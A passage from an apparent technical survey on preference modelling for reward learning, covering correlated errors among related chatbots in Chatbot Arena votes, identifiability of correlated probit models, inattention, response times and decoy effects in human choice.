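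If the errors of unrelated chatbots are independent, the formula above implies correlations of about 0.47 for versions, 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 within a lab. The true correlations are probably higher, since unrelated chatbots may also share some errors.

Xing's theory of inattention, described in the previous section, would suggest the opposite result, because votes between near-copies should respond less to the gap in quality if telling similar answers apart takes more effort. Bakshi and colleagues also considered whether the timing of the votes could explain their result, since the site tends to show new models more often and may pit them against their predecessors. Giving every model a separate score for each week barely changed the multipliers, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

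The treatment of ties makes more difference:

| Votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, ties left out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 2023–24, ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24, ties as half a win for each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties left out | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

People called a tie in 44 percent of votes between versions and 35 percent of votes between unrelated models. It seems that near-copies often look equally good, but when people see a difference, they tend to agree about which is better. Counting each tie as half a win mixes these two patterns and pulls the multipliers towards 1. The multipliers stay above 1 under every treatment of ties in the table, but the size of the effect for versions is uncertain.

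The 2025 figures come from a later release with about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models. Together, its three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004). Each is much less certain on its own, and when the researchers kept only pairs with at least 50 votes, as in the main test, each interval reached 1 or came very close. The release also includes the chatbots' answers, and votes were more decisive between chatbots whose answers were worded more alike. Once the researchers accounted for this similarity, the family labels added little, although they still helped in the 2024 data.

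Correcting for lineage changes the leaderboard little. It moved no model by more than three places and never swapped the order of two siblings, since about 89 percent of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against unrelated models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there were, unless the researchers applied the multiplier.

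### Across prompts and within a prompt

Bakshi and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to reward models. Chatbot Arena gives a chatbot one score for all prompts, while a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt. Suppose two sibling chatbots are both good at poetry and bad at arithmetic. Their results will rise and fall together as the prompts change, and if scores are averaged over prompts, this looks like a shared error. A reward model would score the poems and the arithmetic separately, so this part of the correlation would disappear.

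The researchers asked four language models to judge answers in menus of two or three. When the third answer came from a sibling of one chatbot rather than an unrelated one, it took votes mostly from its sibling, as the red bus takes riders from the blue one. With all prompts pooled, the log-odds of choosing the outsider over the sibling rose by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within each prompt, the increase was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), and it was clear for just two of the four judges. A nested logit with λ between 0 and 1 can't reproduce how one judge reacted to some siblings.

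They also examined human comparisons of text summaries released in 2020. Votes between two summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect nearly vanished in the part of the data meant for training reward models. They consider the result inconclusive. So there is good evidence that using one score per chatbot gives the wrong odds between siblings, but it is unclear whether using one slope gives the wrong gap between two answers to the same prompt, which is what matters for RLHF.

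### What pairs can't reveal

Bakshi and colleagues could estimate multipliers from pairs because they assumed that all pairs with the same relationship share a multiplier. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that, without such an assumption, paired comparisons can never identify the correlations in a correlated probit with three or more options. For any utilities and correlations, infinitely many other combinations make exactly the same predictions for every pair.

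This is easiest to see when all the options have the same average utility. Each option then wins half of its comparisons with any other, whatever the correlations are. Every pairing of the car and the two buses would split evenly, both in a town where the buses' errors are independent and in one where they are identical. We could tell the towns apart by offering all three options at once, because the car would get a third of the choices in the first town and half in the second.

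When the average utilities differ, we can learn only the ratio between a utility gap and the spread of the error from each pair. With three options, there are two independent gaps and three spreads. Choosing the units fixes one of these five numbers, which leaves four unknowns, but the three pairs provide only three shares. A higher share for A could always mean a larger gap or a less noisy comparison.

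Asking people to pick the best of three provides the missing information. Together with the shares from pairs, these choices determine how often people would rank the three options in each of the six possible orders. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that only one set of gaps and spreads fits those six frequencies, apart from the choice of units. For more than three options, they work out the gaps and spreads within each group of three, then link the groups through their shared options. An error that affects every option equally can't be detected, but it never changes anyone's choice.

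The number of answers this requires grows roughly with the square of the number of options. The researchers prove that no method can do much better, because every pair of options has to appear together in enough menus. With 1,000 chatbot answers to compare, there are about half a million pairs. For data on that scale, developers would probably need to assume that the correlation depends on something they can measure, as Bakshi and colleagues did with lineage and wording.

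Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how much the correlations help prediction. They gave each model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two other items the person would prefer. On artificial data with equal average utilities and strong correlations, the softmax and the probit trained on pairs did no better than guessing, while the probit trained on choices among three items was right 79 percent of the time.

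On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the gain was small. For the sushi that everyone in the survey had ranked, accuracy rose from 66 percent with the softmax to 68 percent with the probit trained on choices among three options. Accuracy didn't rise for most of the film data, perhaps because some films are more popular than others and the softmax already captures that. The probit trained on pairs was usually worse than the softmax. In the artificial data it had inferred correlations that didn't exist, so a richer model can make predictions worse when the data don't contain enough information to fit it.

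The correlations mattered more for choosing a set of options. When the researchers used the models to choose the two kinds of sushi that would best serve everyone, the softmax selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two with the highest utilities. The probit trained on choices among three options replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna, so more people had their favourite on the menu.

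### Testing for shared errors with a near-copy

These richer models can account for errors that similar options share, whether the errors come from a passing mood, the choice of prompts or differences between people. Pairwise comparisons are enough to fit the models if researchers know in advance which options are similar and assume that the correlation between errors depends on that similarity. Otherwise, people need to choose among three options. In both cases, researchers need repeated answers from the same people to tell whether the errors come from individuals being inconsistent or from people having different values.

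Researchers could test for shared errors in the kidney survey by adding a near-copy of one patient. Suppose respondents choose patient A over patient B 60 percent of the time, then choose among A, B and a near-copy of A. If the errors are independent Gumbel errors, B will get 25 percent of the choices. If A and the near-copy share all their errors, B will still get 40 percent, and a result in between suggests that they share some. But if A alone gets more than 60 percent, as might happen with the decoy in the first section, no correlation between the errors can explain the result.

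## Does an even split of answers show that two options are equally good?

The votes on related chatbots suggest that one slope doesn't suit every comparison. If people don't notice a difference, they barely respond to it, and the slope can be close to zero.

Suppose participants in the kidney survey split evenly between patient A and patient D, who has as many children as A and would gain about as many years of life. They also split evenly between A and patient E. E's description looks just as good, but it includes an antibody test result from which a transplant doctor would know that E's body will probably reject the kidney within a year. Most participants would choose A if they understood this, but they skip the result or don't know what it means.

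It is hard to choose between A and D because they are close in value, and between A and E because the difference is hidden. A learner that uses the Bradley–Terry model will infer a utility gap of zero in both cases. Xing considers hidden differences more dangerous for AI, since an answer can be fluent but subtly misleading, and a plan can seem helpful but create risks years later. If raters miss the flaw and split evenly, the reward model will score the flawed answer as highly as the sound one.

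### How the cost of attention sets the slope

In the theory of rational inattention, from which Xing derives the slope and the shift, a participant decides how closely to study the records by maximising

(average utility of her choice) − κ × (information used).

The information measures how much her choice depends on the facts of the case. It is zero if she would choose in the same way whatever the records contained, and κ is the cost of each unit. The best strategy makes her log-odds of choosing A, given the facts,

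(1/κ) × utility gap + log(s(A) / s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the chances that she will choose each patient, judged before she has read anything. So the slope β is 1/κ, and the last term is the shift. Both can differ from question to question.

If she has no reason to favour either patient beforehand, the shift is zero. With a utility gap of 3, she chooses the better patient 95 percent of the time when κ is 1, but only 52.5 percent of the time when κ is 30. A learner that assumed a slope of 1 would infer a gap of 0.1 from the 52.5 percent.

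Collecting more labels is a slow way to find out which option is better. Suppose a learner already knows the slope and the size of the gap, and only has to identify the better option with at most a 5 percent chance of error. By a bound that Xing proves, it needs at least 4 labels if the slope times the gap is 1, and at least 325 if the product is 0.1. If the slope is zero, no number of labels is enough. A learner that picks its own questions could waste a lot of effort by repeatedly asking about pairs like A and E, because labels are most informative where people split evenly when every question has the same slope.

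### When no set of utilities fits

If slopes differ between questions, there may be no utilities that fit all the answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between utilities, so they have to cancel out around any loop of comparisons. For three options,

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

Xing shows that a single set of utilities fits the log-odds exactly if and only if the sum is zero around every such cycle, however long. A slope that all pairs share keeps these sums at zero because it multiplies every difference by the same number. Slopes that vary from pair to pair usually make some of them nonzero.

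Passing this test doesn't prove that the utilities are right. If raters give every answer a fixed bonus for its format, as in the earlier example, the bonuses also cancel out around each cycle. And if each prompt has only two answers, there are no cycles to check.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model without checking the cycles. Xing gives an example in which the fitted model reverses a ranking, even though most people choose correctly in every pair.

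Suppose three chatbot answers, A, B and C, have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no shifts. People can easily see that C is worse than B but have trouble seeing what makes A better than either. In the table, ε is a small positive number, and the last two columns show the results when ε is 0.4.

| Comparison | True gap | Slope | Log-odds | Observed wins | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
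| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% | 75% |

Around the cycle, the log-odds add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero, so the learner has to settle for a compromise. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting model is the one that predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. When log-odds are small, the chance of winning is about one-half plus a quarter of the log-odds, so the fitted log-odds must have the same totals as the observed ones. If we set C's utility to zero and write a and b for the fitted utilities of A and B, this gives

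(a − b) + a = ε + ε

(b − a) + b = −ε + 5ε.

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3, so the learner ranks B above A. B also has more wins in the table. With 100 votes on each pair, it wins 40 + 88 = 128, while A wins 60 + 60 = 120. B ranks higher because its advantage over C is so easy to see.

Collecting more votes in the same proportions across pairs would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong order, but changing the proportions could correct it. When ε is small, A comes first if people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. So the ranking depends partly on which comparisons the researchers collected.

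### What the labels leave open

A more flexible model could give each pair its own slope and shift, but then any utilities can fit the choices, as mentioned earlier. Xing's proof is short. Take any utilities and any slopes, and set the shift for each pair to

observed log-odds − slope × utility gap.

The model now fits every choice probability exactly. An even split is consistent with a gap of 0 and no shift, but also with a gap of 3, a slope of 1 and a shift of −3. The second case would mean that people see the difference but have a habit that biases them just as strongly toward the worse option.

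If we rule out shifts and let only the slopes vary, an even split still fits a gap of 3 when the slope is zero. If a pair splits unevenly, we can now infer from the majority which option is better, but not how much better, since a smaller slope can always offset a larger gap. In the example with three answers, the true utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 100, 1 and 0. A larger neural network wouldn't help, and researchers using a Bayesian prior would choose one of these explanations only because of what they had assumed. To determine the size of the gaps, they need either an assumption about which pairs share a slope, like the one Bakshi and colleagues made about related chatbots, or another kind of data.

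### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for broken cycles in an early release of Chatbot Arena votes. He dropped ties and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. He split the variation in the log-odds into the part that a single score per chatbot can reproduce and the remaining, cyclic part.

The cyclic share of the variation was 4.2 percent. Some of this is due to chance, because log-odds estimated from a limited number of votes never cancel out perfectly. In 2,000 simulated datasets where the Bradley–Terry model was true, the cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent and rarely reached 4.2 percent (p = 0.008).

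The best scores lose only about 0.0034 bits of fit per vote, where a vote that could equally go either way carries one bit. Sampling noise probably accounts for more than half of this loss. The result is also weaker if each tie counts as half a win for both chatbots (p = 0.06 on the same pairs). Inattention needn't be the cause either, because the votes come from many people and prompts, and Xing accepts that pooling them can create cycles by itself.

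Bakshi and colleagues found steeper slopes for near-copies, which also seems to be evidence against inattention. But Xing's equation doesn't determine which pairs have low slopes, and near-copies may be easy to compare because they differ in only a few ways.

Economists have found something similar in choices about money. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) predicts how hard a choice is by dividing the difference in value between the options by how dissimilar they are. When people chose between payments spread over time, they were inconsistent in about 5 percent of the problems where a ratio of this kind was highest, and about four times as often where it was lowest. The ratio also predicted how long people took to choose. This would explain why a choice between a parent and a patient with more years to gain is harder than one between two parents. The ratio doesn't explain the case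 of patient E, whose antibody result is a single difference that few people understand.

### Lopsided noise

Even if people pay full attention, an even split can hide a preference. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) consider a person whose utility gap between two options varies from one occasion to the next, and define her preference by the average gap.

Suppose the gap between patients A and B is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. She picks A 60 percent of the time, but the average gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so she prefers B if preference is defined by the average gap. If the two gaps were equally likely, her answers would split evenly, but the average would be −0.5, so she would still prefer B.

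The Bradley–Terry and probit models exclude such cases by assuming that the noise in the gap is symmetric, meaning it favours A by a given amount as often as it favours B by that amount. Without some assumption about the noise, we cannot infer from choices alone which of two options people prefer, however large the majority.

Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person whose appetite for risk varies chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. She slightly prefers the sure payment when she is cautious, but may much prefer the gamble when she is bold. She takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time, even though the gamble's average utility is about 0.05 higher.

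One could object to using the average gap because it assumes that a unit of utility means the same in her cautious moods as in her bold ones, which her choices can't establish. If we defined her preference by the median gap instead, the majority of her choices would always match it. But a value learner that ignores strength of feeling would let a mild preference on three days outweigh a desperate one on two.

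### Which answer comes faster

Response times can provide some of the missing information, because people usually decide faster when they feel more strongly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people answer faster when the gap between how much they value the two options at that moment is larger, in either direction, but they don't need to know how much faster.

Let p be the share of answers that favour A, F(A, t) the share of those answers that come within time t, and F(B, t) the same for answers that favour B. They prove that A has at least as high an average utility as B if

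F(B, t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F(A, t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p simplifies the condition. For any deadline, at least as many answers for A as for B must arrive in time.

This works because each deadline corresponds to a gap size. If A is not behind at any deadline, then gaps larger than any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B. Summed over all sizes, this means the average gap can't favour B.

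Under these assumptions, an even split shows that two options are equally good if both kinds of answer take equally long, because the average utilities are then equal. If the answers for A tend to arrive sooner, so that A leads at some deadlines and never trails, A has the higher average utility.

In the example where A wins 60 percent of the time, the answers for B come from the larger gap and arrive first. B leads at short deadlines and A leads at long ones, so neither patient meets the condition and the learner should draw no conclusion. Response times can therefore stop a learner from trusting a misleading majority, but this condition never lets the learner conclude that the minority's choice is better. Researchers who think the noise is symmetric can use the condition without missing any correct conclusions, because if they are right, the better option always meets it.

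With symmetric noise, response times can rank options that nobody has compared directly. If a participant slowly chooses A over B but quickly chooses A over C, then B is probably closer to A in value than C is, so she would choose B over C.

### Response times in reward learning

Most methods that add response times to reward learning use a drift-diffusion model. Imagine a running total of evidence that starts at zero and drifts towards the better option, with random jolts along the way. The person answers when the total reaches +1 or −1. If the speed of the drift equals the utility gap, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a slope of 2, and the average time is tanh(gap)/gap:

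| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

From a hundred choices, we could hardly tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 4, but the average decision time is a quarter shorter for the larger gap. If we score each choice as +1 or −1, the gap equals the average choice divided by the average decision time.

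Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, turn this ratio into a training method for reward models. The average response time for each pair is difficult to estimate, so they design a loss function in which small errors in that estimate have almost no effect on the rewards. They prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if the learner uses choices alone, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. Their method beat the usual one in experiments, including one on preferences between images.

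Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. They tested it on simulated people and on 42 real participants, who chose between pairs of foods and would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. In the food test, the model saw 16 earlier choices. "New" people in the table come from a group or distribution that the researchers left out of training.

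| People | Accuracy with choices only | Accuracy with response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, like those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, new | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real, like those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real, new | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with new people. With only four earlier choices, the gain for new participants in the food test was about two percentage points. Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their model can't adapt correctly to some new people from choices alone, even with unlimited data. The failure comes from that model rather than the choice data, since an ordinary logistic regression could recover the utilities in their setup.

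*ResponseRank* relies less on an exact formula. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger utility gaps. Because it ranks comparisons only within one rater, a slow reader doesn't look like someone with weak preferences. On simulated data, it needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons to match the Bradley–Terry model. Its test on language models used agreement between raters, instead of response times, as the sign of a strong preference.

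None of these three papers tested response times from people comparing chatbot answers. Such response times would be harder to use because people spend much of the time reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time may depend on the text, though their method tolerates small errors in estimating it.

### Fast answers to hard questions

These methods help more with lopsided splits than with even ones. If answers split evenly, the average choice is zero, so dividing it by response time also gives zero. A learner that used this ratio would infer that patients A and E are equally good, however long people took to answer.

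Xing is more hopeful about response times. He reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap. The slope ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for equal bars to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while a response time carried 0.035 bits. Xing concludes that response times contain the information researchers need to tell a near-tie from a large gap that people failed to see. But the bars were in plain view, so the experiment shows only that people respond faster to larger visible differences. If participants can't interpret E's antibody result, they have no more reason to answer quickly than if A and E were equal.

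They might also answer quickly because they have given up. Gonçalves (2026), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, studies people who can see in advance how hard a problem is and stop thinking when it no longer seems worthwhile. They decide quickly on very easy and very hard problems and take longest on those in between. People who don't adjust to difficulty in this way take longer on harder problems.

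A fast answer can also reflect an easy question rather than a strong preference. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) uses an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which someone chooses between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. She will answer at once, though she hardly cares about the dollar. A method that equates speed with strength would overvalue the dollar, just as the learner in the previous section overvalued one extra month of life.

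Response times may be more useful for removing a shift. Benkert and colleagues analyzed data from an experiment in which different defaults pushed people towards opposite options. They assumed that the two defaults push an indifferent person equally hard, and used response times to estimate how many people truly preferred each option. Their estimate came very close to the choices people made in a version of the experiment with no push.

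Gonçalves suggests finding hidden differences by paying people one extra cent for choosing a particular option. In his model, the cent changes more choices when the problem is more complex, because people are less sure which option is better. But a cent could also sway people who clearly see that two options are almost equal, so the test seems safest for comparing questions with similar stakes.

A more direct test is to make the difference easier to see. In the kidney survey, the researchers could explain the antibody result in plain words to a random half of the participants. If that half favours A over E while the others still split evenly, the others probably missed the difference. For patients A and D, a plainer description should change little. However, the researchers would have to know which line to explain. If nobody has noticed the flaw, they could only give people more time or expert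 help. They would also have to word the explanation carefully, since a dramatic description of organ rejection could push people towards A more than the facts warrant.

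## Why can no random-utility model reproduce the decoy effect?

A random-utility model allows errors with any distribution, including errors that are correlated across similar options. But it assumes that adding an option to the menu doesn't change the utilities or errors of the other options. Psychologists test this assumption by adding a third option to a pair and measuring how people's choices between the first two change.

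### Where the third patient lies

In the kidney survey, patient A has three children and eight years to gain, and patient B has none and fourteen. The researchers could add any of these patients:

| Third patient | Children | Years gained | Effect | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, much like A | 4 | 7 | Similarity | A loses more than B |
| G, more extreme than A | 7 | 2 | Compromise | A gains on B |
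| C, clearly worse than A | 3 | 3 | Attraction | A gains on B |

F appeals to the same people as A, so he takes most of his votes from A, as the red bus takes riders from the blue one. G makes A the middle option, which may look like a safe choice to someone who is unsure how to weigh children against years. C is the decoy from the first section, and psychologists call its effect either the "attraction effect" or the "decoy effect".

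Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues point out in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* that the same option can meet the conditions for two opposing effects. F resembles A but has more children and fewer years to gain than A, so A lies between F and B. The similarity effect would lower A's share relative to B's, and the compromise effect would raise it. An option's position is therefore not always enough to predict how adding it will affect choices between the others.

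### Regularity

Regularity is the rule that adding an option to a menu can't raise the probability of choosing an option already there. Every random-utility model obeys it, and the proof is short. Suppose a participant picks A from a menu of A, B and C. At that moment,

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B) and u(A) + e(A) > u(C) + e(C).

The first inequality alone would make her pick A if only A and B were on the menu. So whenever she would pick A from the three, she would also pick A from the two, and

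P(A from A, B and C) ≤ P(A from A and B).

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on how the errors are correlated, so it applies to the softmax, the probit, the nested logit, and a neural network that has learned its own error distribution. If the inequality holds for each person, it also holds for the group average, so differences between people can't produce a violation as long as the same mix of people sees both menus.

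The similarity effect doesn't break this rule. If A beats B by 60 to 40 and adding F changes the shares to 32 for A, 38 for B and 30 for F, the odds between A and B change, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But neither A nor B gains share, and a model with shared errors can fit the result.

If A and B split the votes evenly and adding the decoy, C, raises A's share to 59 percent, some people must be choosing A who would otherwise have chosen B, which no random-utility model allows.

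### The first decoy experiment

In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) contradicted it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated 40.

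Only about 2 percent of choices went to decoys. Yet the target, the option that was better than the decoy on at least one attribute and no worse on the other, gained 9.2 percentage points on average. Its share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 percent.

The effect was smaller when the same people faced both menus. Two weeks after the first test, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56 percent with the decoy and 53 percent without it. Students switched between the target and its competitor in 109 choices, and 63 percent of those switches were from the target to the competitor, as the decoy effect predicts. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

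The position of the decoy also mattered. Decoys that were worse than the target on its weaker attribute, like the beer rated 40, added 13 points to the target's share. Decoys that were worse only on its stronger attribute, like a $2.20 beer rated 50, added 4 points. This may be because a beer rated 40 widens the range of quality on the menu, so the gap between 50 and 70 looks smaller. But then a beer rated 30 should have raised the target's share even more, and decoys of that kind had no larger effect.

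### What a learner infers from a decoy

Suppose participants split evenly between A and B, but choose A 59 percent of the time, B 39 percent and C 2 percent when C is added. A softmax learner trained only on the larger menu can fit these shares exactly. It will estimate the log-odds of A over B as log(59/39), or about 0.41, and infer a preference for A that people don't show when they compare the two directly. No test of fit on that menu alone could reveal the problem, because regularity only restricts how shares in one menu relate to those in another.

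Showing the learner both menus equally often reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. The best-fitting random-utility model gives A a 54.5 percent chance of being chosen from each menu, which is too high for the pair and too low for the menu of three. If the decoy were near B instead, the same learner would conclude that people lean towards B.

This example also assumes that the even split reflects what people value. The choices don't show that people judge better when they see two patients than when they see three.

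Many experimenters don't test A and B alone, but compare two menus of three, one with a decoy near A and one with a decoy near B. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that a difference in A's share between these menus doesn't necessarily violate regularity. Suppose A and B would each get 50 percent if offered alone. If 2 percent of people choose the decoy near A, and all of them would otherwise have chosen B, A gets 50 percent and B gets 48. If the decoy near B instead takes 2 percent from A, A gets 48 percent and B gets 50. A's share then differs by two points between the menus without ever rising above 50 percent. Under regularity, however, the difference can't exceed the share of people who choose a decoy. A ten-point difference with decoys that hardly anyone chooses would therefore rule out every random-utility model.

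### Two versions of the compromise effect

Whether the compromise effect breaks regularity depends on how the effect is defined. In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described a strong version, in which adding G raises the share of all participants who choose A. This breaks regularity in the same way as the decoy effect. In 1993 he and Tversky described a weaker version, in which A only has to gain relative to B. Suppose A and B each have 50 percent, and adding G changes the split to 45 percent for A, 30 for B and 25 for G. A has gained relative to B, but regularity holds because neither option's share has risen.

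A random-utility model can fit the weaker version, but it may need odd assumptions about what people want. Suppose a quarter of participants hold each of these rankings, from best to worst:

- A, B, G
- A, G, B
- B, G, A
- G, B, A

A and B split the votes evenly when they are the only options. When G joins them, A keeps 50 percent while B and G get 25 percent each, so A beats B by two to one. This happens only because the people who rank G first rank A last. But G has seven children and little to gain from the transplant, so his supporters presumably care a lot about children, and we would expect them to prefer A to B.

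Tversky and Simonson proved that no random-utility model can produce even the weaker effect if G's supporters prefer A to B at least as often as everyone else does. When G is added, his supporters vote for him instead of A or B. Because they preferred A to B at least as often as the remaining voters do, losing their votes can't raise A's share relative to B's.

### How common is the decoy effect?

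Dozens of experiments have found decoy effects, but most of them described every option with numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies with options that people could taste, see or read about without numbers, and found no decoy effect in any. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Adding a watered-down grape drink as a decoy lowered the share who chose the normal grape drink from 53 to 39 percent (p = 0.06). The smallest study had only 68 participants and would have missed a modest effect. But across the 19 studies, decoys lowered the share of the option they were meant to help as often as they raised it.

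Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same but changed how they presented one attribute. They showed a gamble's chance of winning as a number or as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as a rating or as a photograph.

| Options | Presentation | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles (507 people) | Number | 14% | 28% |
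| Gambles (507 people) | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Other gambles (791 people) | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Other gambles (791 people) | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions (240 people) | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions (240 people) | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

They repeated the television study with 4,033 web users. After correcting for random clicking, they again found the decoy effect with ratings and found none with photographs, but this time the target's share did not drop.

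*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the decoy effect, of which 11 succeeded reliably. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that the decoy is worse than the target, and that it is weak in people who already have a firm preference. This could explain some of the failures, though people should easily notice that a watered-down drink is worse. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, emphasized whether options differ in amount or in kind. Grape and cherry differ in kind, so a weak grape drink doesn't make the difference between them look smaller.

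Later work found that the effect can also reverse. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, review experiments in which researchers changed only whether a table listed the options in rows or columns. With options in rows, people showed attraction and compromise effects, and the similarity effect reversed. With options in columns, the similarity effect returned, the attraction effect was weak or absent, and the compromise effect reversed. A kidney survey that shows patients side by side uses the column layout, so it may be less open to decoys than one that lists them in rows.

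In eight experiments that Spektor and colleagues discuss, decoys hurt the target in people's fastest choices and helped it in slower ones, so haste doesn't seem to cause the decoy effect. A learner that gave hurried answers less weight could therefore end up with a larger effect.

The meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations. It found that all three effects reliably change an option's share relative to another option, but that attraction and compromise only weakly raise an option's share of all choices. Only the second finding bears on regularity, the rule that all random-utility models share. So there is strong evidence that menus change the odds between options, but less evidence that people violate regularity. Davis-Stober and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people chose from every possible menu of a set of options. It tested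 all the conditions that random utility imposes and found strong evidence against random utility for only 4 of 141 participants.

The decoy effect is still a concern for surveys like the kidney one, which describe patients with numbers and make it easy to see that C is worse than A. The effect is harder to predict for chatbot answers, which mostly differ in qualities such as tone and coverage. But a rater can easily see that an answer is worse than another if it repeats the other and adds a mistake.

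### How decoys get into pairwise data

A decoy can affect RLHF labels when raters see more than two answers. Most labels concern only two, but some developers have raters rank several answers to a prompt and then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs. If a flawed copy of answer A leads a rater to rank A above B, the reward model receives "A beats B" as an ordinary comparison, usually with no record of the copy. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that sensitivity to the set of options matters most for these rankings.

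The same thing happens when raters pick the best of several answers and developers record that answer as beating each of the others. Language models produce such menus naturally, since two answers from the same model are often alike except that one contains an error.

Researchers can't always avoid the risk by going back to pairwise comparisons, because these don't show how errors are correlated. Raheja and Pochhi cite a similar result for raters with different preferences. Pairwise labels can't identify the mix of preferences, so rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

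A decoy could also affect a pair through memory. Suppose a rater first compares A with C, easily chooses A, and then compares A with B. Remembering C may still make A look better. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which options that people could see but not choose changed their choices much as ordinary decoys do. A remembered option is similar because it can't be chosen either, though it is also out of view. The risk would be greatest in a survey where the winner of each comparison is next compared with a new option, because the winner would always have just beaten something worse. Randomizing the question order would turn much of this shift into noise.

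No published experiment appears to have added a decoy to a set of chatbot answers and measured how human raters respond. The nearest evidence comes from search engines, where crowd workers judge how relevant a document is to a query. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) studied biases in these judgments, including the decoy effect. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) cites the results as proof that documents workers saw earlier affect how they judge later ones. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), people who knew less about a topic tended to rate the target document as more useful. This suggests that raters may be more easily swayed by decoys on subjects they don't know well.

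Tests on AI systems are a poor substitute, and their results conflict. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found decoy effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, although GPT-4 showed none in the first test with mechanical engineers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a commercial model on classification tasks and found the opposite pattern. Adding a category similar to a wrong answer lowered that answer's probability and raised the log-odds of the right answer over it by 0.10 (interval 0.07 to 0.12). But the added category was only similar to the wrong answer, not clearly worse than it, so this test is closer to the red bus example than to patient C.

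Researchers could run a simple test for the decoy effect by showing half of the human raters two answers to a prompt, and the other half the same two answers plus a copy of one with an error added. They would compare how often each group chose the original version of the copied answer. They would need about 480 independent choices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 59 percent, and about 4,350 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 53 percent.

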